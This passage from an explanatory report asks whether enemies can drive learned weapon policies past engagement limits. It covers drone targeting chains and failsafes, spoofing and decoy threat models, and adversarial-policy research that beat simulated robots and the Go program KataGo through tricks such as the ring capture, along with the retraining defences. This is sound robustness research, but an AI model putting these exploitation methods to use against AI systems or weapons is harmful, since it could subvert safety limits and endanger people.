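# Can an Enemy Drive an Autonomous Weapon's Learned Policy Past Its Engagement Limits?

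## What does it mean to push a learned policy past its limits?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Such weapons predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target), has hunted radar transmitters by itself since the 1990s, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). Newer weapons may follow a rule learned through training instead of one written by a programmer.

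A weapon's engagement limits are the bounds that armed forces set on where, when and at what it may strike. An enemy can gain by making the weapon exceed them, since it may then hit its own side, or kill civilians and discredit its owner. Whether a learned policy, meaning a rule produced by training, gives the enemy a new way to do this depends on what the policy is and which parts of the weapon it controls.

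### A rule that nobody wrote

A drone that has to catch intruding drones over a fenced yard reads its sensors many times a second and makes a movement each time. Its policy is the rule that determines which movement follows from which readings. An engineer can write that rule by hand, such as "if the intruder is to the left, turn left." Or the engineer can build a simulator, let a neural network try movements more or less at random, and give it rewards, say ten points for a catch and minus one for crossing the fence. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the network so that movements that led to more reward become more likely. This training by trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and the resulting network is a learned policy. Mathematically, the policy gives each possible action a probability for each observation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected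 total reward.

The intruder needs a policy too, and the easiest way to get a good one is to take it from the same training run. In self-play, the policy practises against copies or earlier versions of itself, so every improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. But the policy then mostly meets opponents that fly as it does. An intruder that flies in a way no copy would can put the policy in situations it rarely met in training, and its training gives no basis for predicting how it will act there. Researchers have deliberately trained opponents to do this, and the next section explains how these adversarial policies work.

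The fence, meanwhile, has become a penalty that can be outweighed. With ten points for a catch and a one-point penalty, crossing raises the expected score whenever it raises the chance of a catch by more than ten percentage points, so a well-trained policy will cross even without enemy trickery. To reduce crossings, a designer can raise the penalty or train a constrained policy, which earns reward while keeping measured violations under a threshold. The designer can also add a safety wrapper, a separate mechanism that blocks forbidden movements before the drone makes them. All three options still depend on the drone having an accurate estimate of where the fence is.

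### Which parts of a weapon might learn

A policy of this kind could control a weapon's movement, its selection of targets, or the release of its munition. Movement is the natural place to start because flight simulators exist and a won dogfight is easy to score. The US research agency DARPA runs a programme on air combat beyond visual range called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. BAE Systems won a $4 million contract under the programme to train models with machine learning, with F-16s as testbeds, according to a company release carried by Soldier Systems (2024). Target selection is harder to train by reward because someone must first assign each target a value. The case for using a fixed rule or a person instead is strongest for release, which is a yes-or-no decision.

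A single weapon can also combine methods. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* proposes simple, near-instant responses for avoiding collisions and obeying urgent human commands, and other kinds of reasoning for tactics.

The best-known fielded weapons that find their own targets follow rules that people wrote. Harpy compares the radar emissions it detects with stored signatures. Phalanx, the gun that defends warships against missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system sort the objects they track by measured properties such as speed and course. No public record confirms that any armed force has fielded a weapon whose targeting or release runs on a policy from reinforcement learning. A weapon described as "autonomous" may or may not use such a policy. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes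 a trial in which drones over Salisbury Plain autonomously picked out targets in woodland, which either a written rule or a learned policy could do.

### The Swedish drone test

A Swedish test shows how easily the two get confused. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a drone had done this while relying on a human-drawn map. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, stressed that the drone needed no human input or outside communications. According to InternetUA's summary of Amir's report, the flight took place in January 2026 over a snowy test range. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot with a live link stood by throughout but never intervened.

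The developer had published its own account in February. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) goes through the chain link by link:

1. A small neural network, which engineers had trained on images, recognises vehicles in the camera picture.
2. Software works out each vehicle's distance from its apparent size and known dimensions, then averages successive estimates until they settle within one or two metres of the true position.
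3. A weighted scoring formula ranks the detected vehicles, and the highest scorer becomes the target.
4. If the target drops out of view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
5. Once the target reappears, a PID controller steers the drone in. This is a textbook formula that corrects course according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing.

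Only the first step was learned in training. People wrote the ranking and the steering, so the drone chose its target in the sense that a formula with human-set criteria gave that target the highest score. The test usefully illustrates engagement limits, but it provides no evidence about how a policy trained by reinforcement learning behaves under attack.

The accounts differ in some details. Scaleout lists the target types as missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles, while InternetUA reports the engineering vehicle, which may have stood in for one of those types. Scaleout names the airframe as an Airolit S1, but InternetUA names the drone as ALMA. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* describes ALMA as a loitering munition that BAE Systems Bofors presented as a concept in January. Scaleout also sets the scene in the Swedish Arctic but gives the test site as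 Karlskoga, several hundred kilometres further south.

Even so, the accounts very probably describe one event. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* links the company to Bofors's Winter Demo 2026 and to an "ALMA Demo". Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that the public demonstration with Bofors ran at −18 °C without connectivity. The February account gives the same temperature.

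The evidence for the map is weaker, because the developer's account doesn't mention one. If the drone does use a map, the map is an engagement limit only if it prevents the drone from releasing a munition outside a set area. It may instead only tell the software where to search.

### Kinds of engagement limit

Operators can limit a weapon by area. In Ukraine, operators of drones that run the company Swarmer's software set a target zone in which the drones look for enemy positions, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*. A limit on time can be a set period or a cruder condition. The Danish firm Nordic Wing says in Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true* that its strike drone destroys itself in the air if it cannot acquire its target, runs low on power or loses its radio link for long. A limit on target class restricts the weapon to certain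 kinds of object, such as the three vehicle types on Scaleout's list.

The number of shots can also be a limit. Swarmer's bombers carry up to 25 small bombs each and, by the same account, keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed. The software's stopping rule therefore depends on recognition, but a bomber that misperceives the target still cannot drop more bombs than it carries.

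Systems differ in how much human approval they require. Nordic Wing's maker says that a person confirms each target. Swarmer's operator orders the strikes and can abort them. Defense and Munitions reported a live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida in which one operator commanded three strike drones against three separate targets. In Sweden, people approved the mission as a whole and kept a veto. A veto needs a working link, which jamming can cut. In the TechRadar interview, Hellander says that a drone that loses its link follows a failsafe people approved beforehand. Depending on the mission, it continues a bounded task, returns, holds or lands. He distinguishes operating without a connection from operating without human authority. That distinction holds only as far as the approved failsafe fits the drone's situation.

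Apart from the payload, nearly all these limits depend on the weapon's state estimate, which is its calculation, from sensor data, of where it is and what is around it. A drone stops where its software places a boundary, even if that differs from the boundary's actual position on the ground. Human approval has a similar weakness. Swarmer's operator, for example, picks from targets marked in drone video. A weapon can therefore break a limit while passing every onboard check.

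### Missing, overstepping and breaking the law

"Failure" can mean that the weapon misses or loses, that it exceeds its authority, or that somebody breaks the law of war. These outcomes need separate treatment because real cases show that each can happen without the others.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because a timing error in its software had grown over many hours of operation. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery failed at its task, but it did not strike anything it was forbidden to strike.

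In March 2003 another Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the soldiers at the controls fired for that reason. The interceptor worked, but the aircraft did not belong to any class of target the battery had authority to attack, although the display showed that it did. Yet hitting one's own side by mistake does not in itself violate the law of war, whose targeting rules mainly protect civilians and fighters who are out of action.

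An attack can also be unlawful when the weapon goes exactly where its commander sends it. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, where the alleged crime lies in the choice of target.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an unintended engagement as force that damages people or objects that the human operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Tornado shootdown was an unintended engagement. A strike on the right tank ten minutes after the time window closed would exceed a limit without being an unintended engagement, because the operators did intend to hit that tank.

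The directive's first version, from 2012, includes spoofing (false signals that a receiver accepts as real) and decoys in its definition of a "failure", as possible causes alongside jamming, other enemy countermeasures and software errors. The directive's stated aim is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely. The January 2023 revision keeps the definition and the list in substance, but widens a requirement about limits. The 2012 version required weapons to complete engagements within the time frame that commanders and operators intend, and the 2023 version adds the geographic area.

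### Three ways in for an enemy who cannot touch the software

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. The one used here assumes that the enemy meets the weapon only on the battlefield and can influence it only by moving, placing objects and sending signals. It excludes hacking, tampering with training data and sabotage in the factory.

An intruder that flies strangely over the fenced yard uses the first channel. The guard drone's sensors report accurately, and any error is in how the policy responds. A dummy intruder on a pole uses the second channel. The camera records it accurately, but the software misidentifies it. A false satellite-navigation signal uses the third channel by corrupting the measurement itself, so the drone may cross the fence while calculating that it is well inside. Hand-written rules are vulnerable to all three, and a hand-written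 ranking formula will rank a decoy as readily as a real vehicle. A learned policy adds risk mainly on the first channel, where it can make mistakes that no engineer wrote and that nobody would find by reading the code.

An enemy that never breaks into a weapon's software can still learn about it by recovering weapons that crash. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of several Russian drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

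One of those drones comes closest to a real case. It hit a wall on 6 July 2026 while heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's account gives no sign that anyone deceived the drone or that it left an area its operators had set, and AI that chooses a final target need not be a policy trained by reinforcement learning. No public record shows an enemy using movements, objects or signals to push a weapon with a learned policy past an engagement limit. This is weak evidence that such weapons are safe, because few if any are known to be in service, armed forces seldom publish their failures, and it is hard to tell from a wreck why the software steered as it did.

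## How can an opponent win by playing badly?

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that is trained against one particular opponent, the victim, and wins by causing the victim to make mistakes. It may play badly against any other opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with simulated robots that run, wrestle and take penalty kicks. The robots have no weapons or engagement limits, so the experiments test only whether an opponent that can do nothing but move its own body can make a well-trained policy fail at its task.

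### The games and the victims

The games came from OpenAI, where Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had built them to see how much skill robots could pick up by competing. Gleave and colleagues used three:

- In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
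- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo, two robots meet in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other has fallen wins. One version uses humanoids and the other uses four-legged robots called Ants.

At every step, each robot receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no camera images.

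Bansal and colleagues trained the robots in pairs by self-play. At first they gave small rewards for standing and walking, because a robot that moves at random almost never scores a goal. They phased these rewards out until only winning and losing counted. Each robot practised against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, because training against only the newest version had worked badly. In humanoid sumo, a policy trained against only the newest version won 25% of its matches against policies trained on other schedules, while one that drew its opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%.

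Gleave and colleagues targeted finished policies that OpenAI had published. These policies had been trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

### Why a fixed victim is easier to beat

In the threat model, the attacker controls only the victim's opponent. It cannot read the victim's network or tamper with its observations, as most earlier attacks on learned policies did. But it may play the victim as often as it likes, and the victim does not learn from those games. Gleave and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

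Freezing the victim's policy makes the attacker's job much easier, because the attacker can then treat the victim as a fixed part of its environment. If the victim were still learning, a trick that worked once might later fail. Suppose a runner swerves 80% of the time when the blocker kneels and runs straight the other 20%. If it falls nine times in ten when it swerves and one time in ten when it runs straight, kneeling brings it down with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The blocker can learn by trial and error that kneeling works, without knowing why the runner swerves.

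Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write the general rule as

q(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the victim's possible actions b.

Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one and a the adversary's action. The victim's policy π gives the probability of each action b, and P describes the game's physics. If π stays fixed, so does q, the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. The adversary then faces an ordinary one-player learning problem, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle.

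Researchers still work with this set-up. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps the victim's policy fixed and lets the attacker influence it only through its own actions, although that attacker can see everything the victim observes. When the victim is a weapon, the assumption that most favours the attacker is unlimited practice. An enemy may meet a type of drone only a few times. To practise as these researchers did, it would need a working copy of the drone's policy and a simulator accurate enough for the results to carry over to real flight.

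### Winning from the ground

In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker, which had learned alongside the runner, won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores and ran for 20 million time steps, under 3% of the number used to train the runner.

According to AIhub, the adversary never touched the victim, either in this game or in the penalty shootout, so it didn't win by getting in the way. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes victims collapsing in a heap or wriggling around in circles.

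In humanoid sumo, a robot that lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a robot lost if it fell before its opponent touched it, which was a draw in OpenAI's version. Under the original rule, many of these falls might not have counted as defeats.

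The 86% figure is also based on limited evidence. Each win rate comes from 1,000 matches, but OpenAI had released only one trained runner for You Shall Not Pass, and 86% is the result for the best of five adversaries. Across the different games, the adversaries beat most victims but not all of them.

### What makes the runner fall?

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't beat the runner. The runner may never have met a blocker on the ground in training, since OpenAI's scoring gave a successful blocker its full reward only if it was still standing at the end. But Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force, and both won under 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, perhaps because a kicker can miss without any help from the goalkeeper. Gleave told AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, that the adversary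 has to find a very specific behaviour that triggers "a glitch or a bug" in the victim.

The best evidence of how the adversary wins comes from a test in which the runner couldn't see its opponent. The runner's input always showed the opponent in a fixed, typical starting position. The normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78% against this blinded runner, but the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. If the adversary had worked mainly as a physical obstacle, a runner that couldn't see it should have done worse. The harm therefore came through the runner's observations, even though they were all accurate. An ideal reasoner never loses by having more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner's network was not guaranteed to do so.

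Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in the victims' networks, which are the numbers that a network's internal units produce at each step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations were in games against other opponents. Games against the adversary produced the least probable activations. In the penalty shootout, the victim's activations were also more scattered against the adversary than against a random opponent.

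This fits the idea that the adversary drives the network into situations where training did little to shape its behaviour, but it doesn't prove it. The network's activations were almost as improbable against the random opponent, which hardly ever won outside the penalty shootout. In humanoid sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as unusual as the random one did. Unusual activations may accompany this kind of failure, but they aren't enough to cause it.

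Victims also seem weaker where the adversary controls more of what they observe. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers a victim observes in humanoid sumo and 15 in the Ant version, and adversaries won far less often against Ants. But the comparison is loose because the bodies differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues noticed that an Ant moving at random was still a good opponent in a small arena, while a humanoid moving at random fell within a few steps. So four legs may protect a victim just by keeping it upright.

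*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports a cleaner test. In a game called Simple Push, two players move on a flat surface with two landmarks, and only the defender knows which landmark is the real target. The 2019 method found no adversarial policy in this game. It began to succeed when the players could also send each other symbols from a set of 50, without any change to how movement worked.

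The attack succeeded mainly when the adversary played the defender. Czempin and Gleave suspect this is because the aggressor has to watch the defender to work out which target is real, so the defender can mislead it. If they are right, how vulnerable a victim is depends on how much it relies on its opponent's behaviour, as well as on how many numbers describe that behaviour. The guard drone over the fenced yard would be in the aggressor's position if it had to guess an intruder's destination from the intruder's flight path.

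### Retraining the runner

One fix is to train the runner more against the adversary that beats it. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% (given as 86% elsewhere in the paper) to about 10%. But a runner trained further against only the adversary lost its ability to handle the normal blocker. A runner trained against both did better, although the normal blocker beat it in 57% of games, up from 48%.

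The researchers then attacked the retrained runners in the same way. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and also beat the original runner. Like the first adversary, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first had never needed to touch it.

Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. Tripping is a more ordinary way to stop a runner, so retraining may have removed the runner's confusion and left the adversary able to win only by physical interference. They suggested that more retraining, against a wider range of adversaries, might protect a policy better. The next section describes later experiments with the board game Go, which were a harder test of that suggestion.

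### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much more a best-prepared opponent can gain against a policy than it could against perfect play. For a policy π,

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, best opponent),

where v* is the average score that perfect play guarantees and v(π, best opponent) is what π scores against the opponent best prepared for it. Researchers usually average this over both sides of the game.

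Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table shows what an opponent scores per game, on average, by always making the same choice.

| Opponent always plays | From games against rock | From games against paper | From games against scissors | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
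| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paper is the best reply, and no mixture of the three options does better. Perfect play is choosing each option a third of the time, which loses nothing on average. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 points a game. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

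The opponent who always plays paper plays badly, since anyone who notices can win every time with scissors. It wins only because of whom it is facing. Much the same was true of the robot on the ground, which beat one runner in 86% of games but lost 99% when that runner's view of it was blocked.

The example also shows why strong opponents can miss a weakness. A perfect player would only break even against the player who favours rock, so a match between them would not reveal the flaw. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder case in a small poker game. Against a weak learned policy, a nearly unexploitable player won only 30% of what the best-prepared opponent could have won.

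### Why self-play can stop short

Self-play should drive a policy's exploitability to zero if skill can be measured on a single scale, because the policy's opponent is always searching for ways to beat it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every player has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, a player that beats its latest copy also beats all the earlier, weaker ones.

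The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked from worst to best, because each beats one move and loses to another. A policy that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, describes such a policy as "chasing its tail". Each version beats the one before it, but the policy makes no real progress.

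The sighted runner did better than the blinded one against the normal blocker but far worse against the adversary, so neither runner is better against every opponent. Players in running and wrestling therefore can't always be ranked from best to worst, even though professionals reliably beat amateurs.

OpenAI's robots practiced against older versions of themselves, which helps a policy stay able to beat those versions but doesn't introduce new styles of play. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports that the robots' policies became so closely fitted to particular opponents that they failed against new ones. To address this, OpenAI added practice partners from parallel training runs. DeepMind found that even practice against a mixture of all earlier strategies was not enough in StarCraft II, so it added exploiters, policies trained solely to expose the main policy's flaws. The resulting system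 ranked above 99.8% of active players, but Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

Even with a clear ladder, self-play can get stuck. Czempin and Gleave point out that the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may settle into a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change but a large one would help. Lying on the ground is a large change for a blocker that has learned to stand and block. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversary from scratch, so it did not start with the normal blocker's upright style.

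Self-play can still work well. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found that well-tuned self-play with standard algorithms matched or beat more elaborate methods built on game theory in about 7,000 training runs, though they accept that naive self-play can produce a policy as exploitable as any policy can be. One likely reason for the good results is that the researchers rewarded unpredictability more heavily than usual, which in rock-paper-scissors pulls a policy towards playing each option a third of the time. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since reported a method that produces policies over 15% less exploitable than those from several comparable methods.

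These results come from games small enough for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly. Rudolph and colleagues used one dice game and four games on three-by-three boards. The results show that self-play can reach low exploitability, but researchers would struggle to tell whether it had done so in a game as large as simulated air combat.

### A trained adversary gives only a lower bound

An exact calculation has to account for every situation a game can reach. Rudolph and colleagues could do this in 30 to 90 seconds for their small games, but two-player no-limit poker has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for an exact calculation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) still describes the calculation as infeasible for large games.

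Researchers can freeze the policy, train an adversary against it and measure how often the adversary wins. This gives a lower bound on how often the best possible opponent would win. In You Shall Not Pass, replacing the normal blocker with the adversary raised the blocker's win rate by 39 percentage points. The runner and its practice partner were therefore not in equilibrium, since one side could gain by switching policy. Nobody knows how much more a better adversary could gain. Bui and colleagues later trained adversaries that won or drew more often than those trained with earlier methods in the three games and the Ant version of Sumo, which suggests that the 2019 adversaries weren't the strongest possible.

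Timbers and colleagues compared this kind of estimate with the true value in games where they could calculate both. In small dice and card games, their trained adversaries found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true value. In a larger poker game, the adversary found only 69% of what it could have won against a very simple policy that always calls, matching every bet and never raising or folding.

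A search for a winning adversary can also fail. In chess, an adversary learned to beat a policy taken from early in training, but not versions trained at least twice as long. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a first game against those versions and so had no success to learn from. The chess policies were far from perfect, since even the fully trained one could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. If an armed force trained adversaries against its own drone and none succeeded, it would have to consider that they, too, had never had a first success to learn from.

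Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, because the best-prepared opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs. The runner in You Shall Not Pass lost to an adversary with less than 3% as much training as the runner had. In Laser Tag, a simple game in which two players on a grid try to hit each other with light beams, Czempin and Gleave's adversaries needed up to about 60% as much training as their victims on average, and some victims were hard to beat at all.

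## Does making a policy stronger, or retraining it, remove the weakness?

The robots that lost to an opponent lying on the ground were poor athletes by human standards, so more skill might have prevented their losses. Go allows a harder test, because Go programs have outplayed the best humans since 2016 and both players see the whole board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

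### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network, trained by self-play, takes a position and estimates who will win and how likely each possible next move is. KataGo can play the move the network rates highest, but normally it searches ahead first. It follows a promising move, a likely reply and so on to a new position, gets the network's estimate of who will win from there, and uses that estimate to decide which line to explore next. Each such pass counts as one visit. During training, the network learns to predict the move the search chose, so later searches start from better guesses.

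Without any search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 search visits a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any person.

Wang and colleagues' adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But during training they could feed any position to a frozen copy of KataGo's network and read its output, whereas the attackers of the 2019 robots could only play against their victims.

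### A rule against early passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting a difference in scoring rules. Human players usually agree on which stones are beyond saving and remove them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained under omit this step, so a few doomed enemy stones can cancel a player's claim to the area around them. The adversary secured one corner and left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed while it was ahead under human scoring, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer rules.

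Wang and colleagues then added a rule by hand that let KataGo pass only when every legal move it had left lay inside territory it could not lose. Passing could then no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. Against an unrestricted copy of itself, the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

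The rule removed the weakness completely because it banned the mistake itself, whatever the opponent did to provoke it, and because a program can check the condition exactly from the board. A ban on releasing a munition outside a set area also doesn't require its author to foresee the enemy's trick, but a program can't check it exactly, because the weapon has to estimate where it is.

But the rule didn't correct the network's other misjudgements. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the restricted KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched at 4,096 visits, and it never used the passing trick. It also won 97.3% of games against the unrestricted KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the rule hadn't created the weakness. Training this adversary took about a hundred times as much computing as training the first, or 14% of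 the computing used to train KataGo, although some of that went on practice against a KataGo that searched.

A rule can therefore remove a known failure and leave others that nobody has found yet. In a smaller example, *Iterated adversarial training*, on the project's website, notes that changing one of KataGo's settings for passing defeats a later adversary, but training against the changed setting would probably have produced a different adversary.

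### The ring

The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This mistake is harder to ban than an early pass because KataGo misjudges the position over many moves, each legal and most harmless in other games.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against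 Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

So an enemy might practise on a system it owns, then use the same idea against one it has never handled. How often this would work against weapons is unknown. These Go programs share a game, a basic design and a training method, while two makers' drones may have much less in common.

### What more search buys

Extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by much for the computation it required. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so either could easily be off by ten percentage points. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The guard drone over the fenced yard has to pick a movement many times a second, and a policy that acts directly on its network's output does no search. The closest Go results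 are those without search, in which the second adversary never lost.

Further training didn't steadily reduce KataGo's weaknesses either, because new ones replaced some of the old. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early version did badly against later versions, while the adversary that beat the latest version did badly against the early one.

The weakness isn't unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues, working independently, beat a private copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when it played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go may be unusually hard to defend.

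### Retraining on the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against the ring trick by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, again by capturing a ring.

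Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 KataGo network, which had received more than twice as much of this training. The original adversary won 0% of its games against it. Further training, using 8% as much computation as the defence, brought the adversary's win rate back up to 92%. A separate adversary exploited an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

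Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that used a larger ring, and it beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

The retraining worked against the rings KataGo had practised on but carried over poorly to other rings. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle, and an experienced player can explain the defence to a novice. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, still calls it an open problem to make a program immune to the ring trick without weakening its play.

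### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether an adversary would run out of successful attacks if the defender kept retraining against them. They trained a KataGo network and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved network.

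The final network beat every earlier adversary, losing only a few per cent of games when it searched. The researchers then trained a new adversary without letting it play the networks from earlier rounds, as a real attacker would have to. The new adversary, which also won with a ring, beat the final network in 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took less than 5% of the computing used to train the final network.

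The adversaries from all nine rounds had also relied on rings, varying their size, their position and the stones inside. So the network had seen many examples of one idea and still hadn't learned it in a general form. *Defending against adversarial policies* describes a similar alternation in the simulated robot game You Shall Not Pass. It kept producing new behaviours, including a blocker doing the splits.

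### A different network

One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones will survive, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer, the design behind large language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly.

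Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from its own self-play games. By their estimate, it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which was never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits, so convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which does little to make a program explore unfamiliar kinds of position. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and they cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that handled ring positions better than a convolutional network alone but still failed on some.

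KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a Go analysis service in the summer of 2026, reports much stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It doesn't mention adversaries, and no published test shows how the new networks perform against an adversary trained to beat them. Their greater strength in ordinary games is poor evidence that they would resist one, because the versions that lost to adversaries were already strong. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

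### How much harder the attacks became

The defences did make attacks harder to mount, and those attacks usually became less effective when the defender searched more. Each row of the table shows how one adversary did against one version of KataGo. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments by the research group FAR.AI.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
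|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

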